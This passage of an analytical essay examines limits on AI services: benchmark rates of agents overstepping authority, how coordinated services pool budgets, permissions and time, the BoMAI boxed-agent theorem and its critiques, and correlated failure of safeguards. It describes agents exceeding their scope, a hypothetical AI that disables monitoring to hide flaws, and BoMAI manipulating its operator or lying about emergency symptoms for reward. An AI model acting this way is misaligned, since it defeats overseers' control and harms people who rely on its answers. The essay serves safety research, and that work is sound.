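| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
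| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out. The true rates of overstepping are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. When people rechecked 50 runs by hand, they found that the automatic scoring had missed no violations, but about a quarter of those it had flagged were false alarms.

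Stating the limits in the request also reduced overstepping. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph describing what the user had consented to raised the rate of overstepping by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. With GLM-4.6, the rate rose from zero to 17.1 percent. In a broader set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points, so the larger figures probably apply to cases where the boundary is easy to miss.

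Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, similarly found that models can follow an explicit boundary. Three models given a written policy made the right decision 97.3 to 100 percent of the time. When ten models judged a proposed action without an explicit rule, they were far less likely to approve it if the user had not requested it. For example, they would approve a calendar edit for a user who asked to move a meeting, but usually not for one who asked only about conflicts. But all ten stopped to ask the user less often when they had tools and had to do the task themselves, and in one model the rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. A factory that tests its scheduler by asking what it would do could therefore get a misleadingly cautious answer.

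Models newer than the three in the table still overstep often. Zhang and Li's team collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. They left the forbidden actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish every task without them. Across four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, the agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination to 26.6 percent for the worst.

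Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That goes too far, because they built the tasks from known failures, and ordinary work may contain fewer traps. On the other hand, they counted only the violations they had defined in advance for each task, so the agents may have committed others. Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable than the overall rate:

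- More reasoning made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.
- In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did, at 23.5 percent against 17.6 percent.
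- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest.

The last result agrees with what Qu and colleagues found in OpenHands, but it is only a correlation, and agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The choice of agent program mattered much less here than in their study. The three programs, one of them OpenHands, had overall rates between 18.1 and 19.7 percent. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the benefit of switching to a program that asks more often is uncertain.

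Every AuthorizationBench task has an authorised way to finish. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) instead has 30 security tasks in which an agent can reach the objective only by leaving its authorised scope. Each task comes in one version that states the scope and another that does not. Testers can use the second version to check whether the agent has the skill to reach the objective, so that they don't mistake incompetence for obedience.

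In 2026, AI agents went beyond the bounds of tests that developers had given them. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Sol had the best single result in AuthorizationBench, so a model that usually respects its limits when it can succeed within them may still break them often when it can't.

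Astra's result is a large improvement, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work. Independent testing by AISI was less favourable and found that the model would still pursue out-of-scope actions, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

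## What happens to the limits when services are combined

The factory example has used one scheduler so far, but Drexler's scheme involves many services working together. A limit that holds for each service may not hold for the group.

Suppose the factory's owner has five depots, each with its own scheduler. Another service, the coordinator, divides each day's orders among the depots, reads the five schedules and keeps notes. It can also start extra scheduler runs and move unspent money between depots. The owner scores the coordinator on the firm's delivery costs for the month.

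| Limit | One scheduler | Five schedulers with the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One depot's schedule for one day | A month of deliveries for the whole firm |
| Time | One hour, then a reset | At least 105 scheduler hours in 21 working days, linked by notes |
| Resources | $50 a day | $250 a day, which the coordinator can concentrate on one depot |
| Scope | Read one order book, write one file | Read everything the schedulers pass on, influence every lorry |

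### Run times, budgets and permissions

Resetting the schedulers does little if the coordinator keeps notes on what they did. It can give each new run a summary of the last, and so turn a series of one-hour runs into a month-long project. To prevent this, the operator would have to clear the coordinator's notes too, or restrict them to a fixed format.

Experience can also pass between services through training. In section 16, Drexler recommends pooling the experience of many agents, as the makers of self-driving cars do, and training them centrally. Five depots would collect 250 days of experience in 50 days. This is a good way to improve the schedulers, and the developers can test each new version before releasing it. But what one scheduler does today can then affect how all five behave next month, even if the operator resets each of them every night.

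A group also has more to gain from a detour. Suppose one of n schedulers stops for c minutes to set up something that lets all n work g times as fast, with T minutes left. If the score counts the work of the whole group, the detour pays when

T > c(1 + 1/(n(g − 1)))

With n at 1, this is the threshold for a lone scheduler. For a ten-minute detour, the time left must exceed:

| Working rate after the detour | 1 scheduler | 5 schedulers | 20 schedulers |
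|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 110 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2 times | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

Spending ten minutes on a 10 percent improvement when an hour is left is worthwhile for a group of five schedulers, but not for one working alone. Even in a group, a scheduler scored only on its own depot would ignore the benefit to the others, which is a good reason to keep the scores separate.

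Other services can also shorten the time a service needs to acquire resources and use them. Richard Ngo once asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized Drexler's report, whether a bounded service would seize more resources if it could use them for its goal. Shah said that it would, but that the hope was that no service could seize a lot of resources and use them productively before its time ran out. That hope is weaker when a scheduler can call on services that already have computers, money and staff.

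Budgets can also be combined. If four depots have a quiet day and each spend only 5 of their 50 dollars, the coordinator can move the remaining 180 dollars to the fifth depot, which then has 230. A cap on tokens can fail for the same reason. If a break-in needs ten times as many tokens as one run may use, ten runs might still manage it together if the work divides neatly and the notes are good enough.

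The problem gets worse if services can start other services. Suppose each one can start two more, and each new service gets its own 50 dollars. After ten rounds there are 2,047 services with a combined budget of 102,350 dollars. The operator can prevent this by making every service pay for the ones it starts out of its own budget, so that the whole group shares the original 50 dollars. With this rule, a budget is probably the easiest of the four limits to preserve in a group, because money and tokens can be counted and divided. The rule works only if it covers every service the group can reach, including those of outside suppliers.

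A limit on how hard each scheduler searches does not limit the combined system to the same degree. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer in the earlier example chose the fraudulent schedule once in a hundred runs. If the coordinator asks for a hundred such schedules and uses the one with the highest score, the chance of fraud is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The coordinator's selection makes the combined search much harder than any single scheduler's.

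Combining services also combines their permissions. Cancelling a rival's booking takes a booking reference and an email account. The firm's accounts service might come across the reference on an invoice, while its customer service assistant can send email. Neither could cancel the booking alone, but together they could if the coordinator passed the reference from one to the other. Five services that can each read one source and change one thing create five connections between sources and actions when kept apart, but 25 when they can exchange messages freely, because information from any source can then be used for any action.

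The operator therefore has to control what the services tell one another. For example, the depots might send the coordinator only the number of orders they can handle. Drexler considers the ability to shape and monitor these messages one of the main safety advantages of separate services. But in correspondence with Shah, he suggested that services could communicate through opaque vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode meaning in a form people cannot read. Shah replied that closer integration would make it harder to know what information a service lacks, and harder to notice malicious behaviour. Opaque messages are a serious problem for scope limits because an operator can't restrict a message's content without knowing what it means.

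### Many small tasks and one large goal

Suppose the coordinator gives a small haulage company so much work for three weeks that the company drops its other customers, then gives it nothing until it agrees to lower its prices. The plan exists only in the coordinator's choice of tasks, since each scheduler was just asked for one day's schedule with a certain list of hauliers and produced a good one.

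In section 28, Drexler discusses a much larger case, curing cancer. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system given this goal might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that cancer research naturally consists of many tasks that different systems could do, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, managing projects and reviewing proposals. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all. Patients, doctors and regulators would also keep their present roles, because the law requires oversight of experiments on people.

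This is a convincing description of how research is organised. Kidnapping patients would not help a system model proteins. But someone still has to decide which experiments come next to serve the broad goal of curing cancer, and at present people and institutions do this. Drexler counts selecting and supervising services as bounded tasks too, but a series of bounded decisions can still serve one goal for years, as the coordinator's decisions did for a month.

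### The plan maker and the plan executor

Shah and Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, argued about this in 2019. Dai asked why someone couldn't build an AGI by connecting a few services in a straightforward way. Shah replied that connecting services with short horizons would not by itself make them optimise over the long term, and asked where that optimisation would come from.

Shah gave the example of splitting any long task between a plan maker and a plan executor. The plan maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and the plan executor takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Both are bounded, so both could be services. He said the combination would be generally intelligent but would not have convergent instrumental subgoals.

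Dai assumed that long-term strategic planners would be among the available services, since Drexler's section 27 describes AI systems that suggest strategies. If someone asked such a planner to cure cancer, he did not see why being a bounded service would stop it from returning a plan that caused human extinction and included steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. He thought developers could rule this out by specifically designing the services to accept human correction, but then the safety would come mostly from that design rather than from their being services. He accepted that a person could read the plan and reject it, but he worried that someone in a hurry to build an AGI would remove the part that made plans suitable for human readers and have the planner write directly for machines.

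Shah conceded that he had been wrong. He said the dangerous subgoals were still there, but "one level up", because they belonged to the plan rather than the service that wrote it. He felt this was a different, easier kind of problem, though he couldn't really say why. He thought that if inspecting plans was easy enough, it might become standard practice, and people would gain little by skipping it. Dai said he only vaguely understood this. They agreed that the question was an important crux, and Shah accepted that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

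Shah was probably right that the problem is easier. A plan maker scored only on its plan gains nothing by running past the hour, even if the plan includes keeping some other system running for ten years. It also has no reason to resist if somebody rejects the plan, provided that its score doesn't depend on the plan being accepted. An agent already carrying out the same plan would have a reason to resist abandoning it.

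This advantage depends on someone reading and understanding the plan. A plan with 10,000 steps would take about 167 hours to check at one minute a step, and the harmful part might be a combination of steps that look harmless separately. The executor offers little protection, because it handles one step at a time and doesn't need information about the plan's overall effect.

The advantage also shrinks if the two services run in a loop. Long plans go wrong, so the executor would have to report back and the plan maker would have to write a new plan. Suppose the regulator is about to stop the project. Each run of the plan maker gets the same goal and an up-to-date report, so each new plan may include steps to protect the project from the regulator. No single run has the goal of preserving itself, but the two services together behave much like an agent that does. A reader who approved the first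 plan would have to check every revision.

Dai later asked why it would be hard to connect a plan maker to an executor and give the executor internet access. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and its aim would depend on the user's request. Having separate parts would also allow safety measures, such as inspecting the plan or checking it against a model of human approval. Shah admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. It does show where people could intervene, although the hurried builder Dai described would not do so.

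### A service that coordinates the others

Ngo objected that combining many services to do new tasks well seems to require a broad understanding of the world, and that the service combining them would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If that service pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve it, and their short horizons would then offer little protection.

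Shah did not think broad understanding was a problem, since a translator needs it too. He agreed that a service with long-term goals would be dangerous, though people could still watch which services it called and limit the information it received. His main reply, which Ngo had anticipated, was that the coordinating service could consist of bounded services. They agreed that their dispute was about how well such work can be divided.

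The firm could divide its coordinator's job among three services. One might assign today's orders and be scored today, another might forecast next week's demand and be scored on accuracy, and a third might report unusual costs to a manager, who decides what to do about them. None of them has a monthly score, so none gains by making a haulier dependent on the firm. But none would discover a good long-term strategy either, such as paying a little more now to keep a reliable haulier in business, so the manager would have to think of it. Myopic training has much the same drawback for a single system.

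An influence diagram can show where the long-term incentives are. Each decision, event and score is a point, and an arrow runs from each point to any other it affects. A service can gain by influencing an event only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that event, to its own score. In the original arrangement, arrows lead from each schedule to the deliveries, the haulier's finances and the coordinator's monthly score. If each scheduler's own score is final when it writes the file, none of these paths leads to that score, so only the coordinator has a reason to put pressure on the haulier.

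If the developers also train the schedulers on the monthly costs, five more services have that reason, even though they still run for only an hour. Dividing the coordinator's job and scoring each part immediately removes the long paths. However, the diagram shows only what the scores reward, and the experiments on myopic training showed that a system can learn something other than what its scores reward.

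Developers may have good reasons to add those long paths. One participant in the discussion with Shah imagined a language service that supplies a translator, a keyboard's auto-correction and several text classifiers. The language service would improve if each of them sent back its errors for training. Developers could train larger and larger parts of a network of services together this way, so there is a range between separate services and a single trained system. Shah broadly agreed, and thought the main drawback would be that people could no longer interpret what passed between the services.

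Shah also expected a single system trained end to end to eventually outperform a structured set of services on any particular task, given enough data, computation and capacity, although the structured set may cope better with unfamiliar situations. Drexler disagrees in section 17.4, saying that general ability involves many tasks with different goals, so it is unclear what it would mean to train all of it end to end. He told Shah that direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek were likely to be sparse.

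The success of general language models weakens this case for separate systems, but it is less informative about coordination. A firm can use the same model in five schedulers and still give each one a separate score, separate files and a short time horizon. It is less certain that the firm can divide a coordinator's work as cleanly. In section 26, Drexler divides engineering design into discussing what the client wants, turning it into a specification, and generating and testing designs. That works well because the job ends with a proposal. A coordinator has to act, see what happens and adjust, and the value of today's decision may depend on what it intends to do next week. Ngo gave his comments on Drexler's report as an example of work that is hard to divide, because he had to keep an overall impression of the ideas in mind as he wrote.

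People could keep the long-term decisions for themselves. Drexler expects senior managers to do so, since a system that makes excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Ngo expects firms to replace them for the sake of efficiency. He argued that there is no reason to have a chief executive who can't improve on the system's advice, and that a firm might tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Shah compared the human role to following a map program's directions while checking that the road isn't closed. Ngo thought that would give the AI the role of today's chief executives and people the role of a board. A board can dismiss an executive, but it might not notice a run of small decisions, such as three weeks of generous orders to one haulier.

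### Whether a group of services is an agent

In section 6, Drexler discusses the idea that a system of rational agents must itself behave as one agent, and calls the case for it extraordinarily weak. Each service may have a utility function, but there is no standard way to add them together. Game theory also shows that rational agents can reach outcomes that are worse for all of them. For example, two of the firm's schedulers might bid against each other for the last available lorry and both end up paying more, whereas a single agent in charge of both depots would not bid against itself.

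His more basic objection, in section 6.8, is that a client can deal with the members of a group separately. The manager can ask one scheduler for a plan and another to criticise it. Treating the group as one agent assumes that this is impossible.

These arguments show that a group of services need not be an agent, but a particular group may still be one. The coordinator gives the five depots a common goal and stops them from bidding against each other, which is what the owner bought it to do. If the manager hears from the schedulers only through the coordinator, the firm also loses the separate communication that Drexler relies on. He says in section 13.3 that fully developed AI services would include one that provides a seamless interface to the rest.

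In section 6.9, Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an AGI agent, and he expects unintended and perverse interactions among services to be routine. Section 14.8 warns that connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He wants engineers to study how to build stable and transparent systems, and he wants research on what an emerging agent would look like. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, so he thinks a better understanding of the risks would let people use a wider range of designs safely.

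He also accepts that something like the convergent instrumental goals would appear in the system as a whole. Services that people find useful keep running, competition improves technology, and successful services bring in resources, by trade or by fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and says in section 19.8 that, like the tendencies of an economy, they don't amount to a will.

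The distinction matters because a tropism doesn't involve a plan to defeat the person who tries to stop it. If the owner switches off the coordinator, an economy-like system has no central planner to look for a way around the decision. But the owner may still find the coordinator hard to switch off, because after two years the depots may have no staff who can make a schedule by hand, and a day's stoppage may lose the firm customers. This dependence gives the system some of the protection that self-preservation would, although no service sought it. None of the four limits on the individual schedulers addresses this dependence.

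### Services that check other services

A group of services has one safety advantage over a single system, which is that some services can check the others. Drexler argues in section 20 that people can prevent such services from colluding. He considers question-answering systems, some of which propose answers while others criticise them. Collusion is hard when there are many systems with different knowledge and objectives, when each makes a single decision that the others mostly can't observe, and when one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Fixed systems with no memory also can't negotiate or adapt to one another.

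The firm's schedulers meet few of these conditions. There are only five of them, they make the same kind of decision every day, and the coordinator tells each one what the others did. If they all use the same language model, they are also very similar.

Checkers that share a model with the schedulers can fail without any collusion. Suppose the firm has three services inspect each schedule for illegal working hours, and each misses 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, only one violation in a thousand will get past all three. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the second and third will catch nothing the first missed, and one violation in ten will get through.

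In a footnote, Drexler considers the extreme case of superintelligent systems that guess that others like themselves exist and cooperate with them without exchanging messages. He answers that they would also guess that unlike systems were judging them, and would recognize that deception was risky. This answer requires the judges to differ from the systems they judge. In section 12.8, he counts diversity as an advantage of services over AGI agents, which might share so much knowledge and so many objectives that several of them would be no better than one. A firm that runs its coordinator, schedulers and checkers on the same model gives up much of that advantage. The firm could regain some of it by buying the checkers from another developer and giving them direct access to the order books, so that they don't rely on the coordinator for information.

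## Which limits are sufficient and which are necessary

Whether the firm should spend its money on better checkers, tighter permissions or lower caps depends on which limits it could do without. A limit is sufficient if it prevents the danger by itself, and necessary if removing it brings the danger back.

It helps to start with a single harmful act. In an earlier example, the scheduler cancelled a rival's bookings with false emails to free some lorries. This is a harmful detour, a step outside the job that hurts somebody and helps with the job. A system that chooses actions to raise its score will take such a detour only if four conditions hold:

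- It improves the objective. The extra lorries have to raise the score by more than the fraud lowers it.
- It pays back in time. The lorries have to come free before the score is final.
- It is affordable. The scheduler needs enough money and computation to write and send the emails.
- It is within reach. The scheduler needs an email account and the booking reference.

The limits on task, time, resources and scope each target one condition that the fraud requires. So in principle, each limit is sufficient to prevent the fraud, and none is necessary as long as another works.

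Abilities can combine in a similar way. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* adopts Adam Shimi's view of the alignment problem as dealing with impact of unknown size that nobody can interrupt. It proposes keeping a system weak in the abilities that would be dangerous in combination with the ones its users want. For example, a scheduler that is excellent at planning but hopeless at deception could not carry out the fraud.

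Real limits rule out some detours but not others. A one-hour deadline and a 50-dollar cap both prevent an AI from training a more capable successor, but neither stops it from sending the false emails. If the top score is fixed, the AI can still gain by becoming more certain of reaching it. If its permissions block email, it can still leave a misleading note in the file.

Each limit therefore has a gap, which is the set of harmful detours it lets through. If the gaps are G₁, G₂, G₃ and G₄, the detours that remain possible are those in

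G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃ ∩ G₄

A limit is sufficient if its gap is empty, meaning that it blocks every detour. It is necessary if it blocks a detour that the other three limits all let through. Whether a limit is necessary therefore depends on the other limits in place, while its sufficiency does not. Two limits with nearly the same gap, such as the deadline and the cap here, add little to each other.

The four conditions don't cover every harm. A service can do its task badly without taking a detour, for example by producing a schedule that breaks the law on drivers' hours. An agent can also misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder, even though it gains nothing by doing so. Permissions can prevent some of these accidents, but a deadline or a price does little to prevent them.

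### Keeping one limit and removing one

Internal and external limits need separate tests because internal limits remove the benefit of a detour, while external limits mostly make the detour too slow, too resource-intensive or impossible.

In the first test, the scheduler has only internal limits. It runs on an ordinary office computer with email, internet access and a company card. The test assumes that training succeeded, so the system follows its score.

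| Internal limit | Harm still possible with only this limit | Does the danger return if only this limit goes? |
|---|---|---|
| Task: full marks for one schedule that delivers every order on time | Fraud, or hiring every lorry in the county, to make success slightly more certain | Partly. There is always a better schedule to pursue, but costs and side effects still count |
| Time: nothing after the hour counts | False emails in the first minute | Partly. Slow schemes such as making a haulier dependent become worthwhile if they are cheap and the side-effect measure misses them |
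| Resources: every dollar lowers the score | False emails, or the use of computers that nobody charges for | Mostly as waste, such as a huge bill for a little extra certainty |
| Scope: effects beyond the file lower the score | Illegal hours in the schedule, and any effect that the measure misses | Yes. False emails are quick and cheap, and they help to finish the task |

In the second test, the scheduler has only external limits. Its score is the firm's profit for the year, with no penalty for spending or side effects. The test assumes that enforcement works as designed.

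| External limit | Harm still possible with only this limit | Does the danger return if only this limit goes? |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the software accepts one schedule and discards other output | Anything that bypasses the schedule file, such as emails and purchases | No. The permissions still allow only one file |
| Time: the operator stops and resets the scheduler after an hour | False emails, or a copy on a rented machine that the operator never stops | Slightly. The scheduler has longer to find flaws in the other limits |
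| Resources: the account refuses charges above 50 dollars | False emails, free trials and other people's computers | Mostly as a bill, since the scheduler can buy nothing except its own computation |
| Scope: the scheduler can read the order book and write one file | Illegal hours, or a note that persuades the dispatcher to grant more access | Yes. The fraud fits within both the hour and the budget |

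Every limit leaves some harm possible in both forms, so none is sufficient alone. The scope limit is the only one whose removal clearly brings the fraud back in both tests. This is awkward for the core of Drexler's argument, because none of its four premises is a scope limit. His point about longer-term subgoals doesn't cover the false emails, because their benefit arrives within the hour. He needs the penalty for side effects to exclude them.

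These answers are specific to a scheduler whose whole job is to write a file. A purchasing service has to send emails and spend money, so its permissions must include the channels used for the fraud. Restricting its permissions would therefore make less difference, and safety would depend much more on its objective. For a service that writes ten-year strategies, the time horizon over which it is scored matters more than it does for the scheduler.

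Removing one limit at a time can also make a useful limit look pointless. The billing cap seems unnecessary in the second test only because the permissions already prevent the scheduler from buying anything. If an employee gives the scheduler internet access by mistake, only the cap stops it from renting a thousand machines. A firm that dropped every limit that seemed unnecessary when removed alone would have no backup for the permissions.

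### The boxed myopic agent

The main formal result on a pair of limits concerns a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces it to address a familiar worry about reinforcement learning, that a capable enough agent could take control of whatever supplies its reward and then neutralise anyone able to interfere. BoMAI is designed to be at least as capable as a person but to have no use for power over the outside world.

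BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step, and then the door opens. Episodes also end when they reach a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

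The room is an external scope limit, and BoMAI's one-episode objective is an internal time limit. Even if BoMAI could persuade the operator to seize a data centre on its behalf, the operator would have to leave the room first, and by then every reward in the episode would be final. Nothing that happens outside can raise those rewards, so BoMAI has no reason to arrange it.

That argument is about BoMAI's real incentives, but BoMAI acts on beliefs it has to learn. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model of the world and plans with it. In one model, the reward might be whatever the operator types, and in another, whatever number the computer's memory holds. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. Under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting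 an outside process that later alters the memory.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a probability proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 1/2, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable at the start. The idea is that a model has to spend memory to track how the outside world changes during an episode. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and update it afterwards, when memory is free.

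Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in a share of episodes that shrinks towards zero. They use a mentor because an agent that explored on its own might try something catastrophic.

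The safety theorem assumes that BoMAI considers a true model of the world, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the room is really sealed. BoMAI can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives.

The memory assumption is the most unusual of these. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence for it in ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. For each task, they compared the width of the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores with the number of variables describing the task. Width tended to rise with the number of variables, from 20 units or fewer for the two smallest tasks to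 1,600 for one of the two largest.

This is weak support, as they admit. The two largest tasks both have 24 variables, but one needed a network four times as wide as the other, so width partly measures difficulty rather than the number of variables. The assumption is also about adding an outside world to a model of a room, but they never compared a task with a larger task that contained it.

### Why the proof needs both the room and the episode

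The proof depends on timing. Let t₁ be the earliest moment at which BoMAI can affect the outside world, and t₂ the moment at which its last reward becomes final. BoMAI has nothing to gain outside if

t₁ ≥ t₂

Without the room, t₁ is the start of the episode. BoMAI still maximizes reward only within the episode, but it could spend the first ten minutes hiring someone to push the operator aside and enter the maximum reward for the remaining fifty. Cohen and colleagues make this point about a variant of BoMAI scored on how well the operator predicts events after reading its text. Without the room, that variant would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

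Without the one-episode objective, t₂ never arrives. The room then only delays BoMAI, because the operator eventually leaves. A BoMAI that valued rewards in later episodes could persuade the operator to make changes outside the room that would increase those rewards.

A sealed room and a one-hour episode would not be enough if the door could open without ending the episode. If the door opened at minute ten and BoMAI were still scored until minute sixty, it could send the operator out on an errand that raised its score. Because opening the door ends the episode, t₁ never comes before t₂.

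Under the theorem's assumptions, a scope limit and a time limit are together sufficient against this danger, and the proof fails if either is removed. BoMAI has no task limit, because it has no target at which it stops trying, and no resource limit, because its objective doesn't penalize computation. (The memory penalty applies to its models of the world, not to the computation it uses.) So the theorem is evidence that task and resource limits are not always necessary.

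The factory could copy the timing rule by withholding each schedule from the dispatcher until somebody has scored it and closed the run. A scheduler that optimized only for that score would gain nothing from a misleading note to the dispatcher, though it could still try to mislead the person who scores it. But the factory would have to rely on somebody's judgement of the schedule rather than on its results, as in myopic training with an overseer's approval.

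### Objections to the theorem

Much of the criticism of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) came from readers of a draft, which Cohen posted online with prizes for good objections. The draft called the agent itself "benign". Wei Dai objected that an agent might fit that description and still manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward. Cohen then changed the word to "unambitious". He later replaced the method for weighting the models, after Paul Christiano and others found problems with it.

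Dai's objection still applies to the published version, because the operator is inside the room. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that hypnosis, or something similar, would be the best way to get reward if the episodes and answers were long enough. The operator could then still be affected after leaving the room. For instance, BoMAI might convince the operator of a world view that implies generosity towards AI systems, and the operator might spread it.

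Cohen replied that BoMAI would not be choosing its words for their effect outside, so it could cause a catastrophe there only by accident. If an operator came out hypnotised, people could change the design and try again. Dai answered that repeated fixes might be risky, since each would block one form of manipulation and leave BoMAI to find another, which could be worse.

Cohen is right that an accident is much less likely than a plan. *An AI-in-a-box success model* similarly predicts that agents that care about only one question-and-answer episode will avoid long-range persuasion and manipulation. But the theorem does not cover how much damage an accident could do. Dai suggested limiting the number and length of BoMAI's answers, which would add a third limit to the two in the proof.

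Dai also found a case in which the timing rule creates a bad incentive. An operator might describe some symptoms and ask whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, the operator will leave and BoMAI will lose the rest of its reward, so it gets more reward by answering no. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can judge without leaving the room. Christiano objected more broadly that such a system gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good, and that its users could fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

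The theorem also doesn't cover what happens before BoMAI settles on benign models. Christiano pointed out that results of this kind assume that nothing irreversible goes wrong in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues give a plausible but informal reply, that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

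### How limits fail together

BoMAI's two limits protect people only as a pair, whereas the factory's limits sometimes back each other up. The difference has a large effect on the odds. Suppose that each of four limits fails with probability 0.1, and that the failures are independent. If one working limit is enough, the danger gets through only when all four fail, which has probability

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

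If the protection needs all four to work, a single failure is enough to defeat it, and the probability is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

The same four limits are thousands of times less reliable in the second arrangement. A third possible arrangement groups the limits into two pairs like BoMAI's. A pair works only if both of its limits hold, but one working pair is enough for safety.

Now add a common cause, a single event that defeats all four limits at once, and give it a probability of 0.05:

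| What the protection needs | Chance of failure, independent limits | Chance of failure with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four limits | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Either of two pairs | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| All four limits | 34.4% | 37.7% |

The common cause makes the best arrangement about 500 times worse and hardly changes the worst one. Improving the individual limits doesn't help much. If each failed only one time in a hundred, the top-right figure would still be 5 percent. All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a firm that relies on backups should worry most about whatever could defeat them all.

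Which row applies depends on the argument for safety. If Drexler's optimisation argument in section 8.4 needs all its bounds and charges, its internal limits belong in the bottom row. When a detour requires both access and money, either file permissions or a billing cap can stop it, so those limits are closer to the top row.

Independence is also an optimistic assumption when the system is searching for a way past the limits. The more detours it can consider, the less protection the extra limits provide. A probability of 0.0001 applies to one detour, but if a scheduler could consider 10,000, each with an independent 0.0001 chance of getting past every limit, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63 percent.

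The most worrying common cause of failure is a system that misrepresents its objective. Internal limits all depend on training, so they can all fail together if training produces a system that pursues something else and behaves well only while people are checking. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes three internal limits: a penalty on reasoning, which starts small and rises steeply; goals that the AI can fully satisfy; and short-sightedness. Kulveit thinks the penalty works best alongside other mechanisms. That is sensible, but a system that only pretended to have adopted one of these limits might be pretending about the others too.

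*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives a hypothetical example of how such a system could arise. An AI called Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work by disabling the monitoring. The developers catch some of this and penalise it in training, but the penalties mostly teach Alex to avoid misbehaviour that the developers could plausibly catch. They repeat this until they see no misbehaviour. A clean record like Alex's could also weaken the external limits at the factory, because a manager who trusts the scheduler may give it email, a larger budget and longer runs.

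More ordinary causes can also disable several limits at once. One administrator's account might control the file permissions, the billing cap, the timer and the software that accepts the schedule, so a stolen password would defeat all of them. A manager who is behind on Christmas deliveries might switch off all the limits for a week.

The firm can reduce these risks by combining internal and external limits, because a training fault doesn't break file permissions and a stolen password doesn't change the scheduler's goals. Suppose there are two limits of each kind, each failing with probability 0.1 as before. A training fault defeats both internal limits with probability 0.05, an enforcement fault defeats both external limits with the same probability, and the two faults are independent. If one working limit is enough, the chance that all four fail is about 0.35 percent, compared with 5 percent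 when one cause can defeat them all. Much of that gain disappears if the person who sets the permissions bases their strictness on how well the scheduler has behaved.

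## How defenders and critics rank the limits

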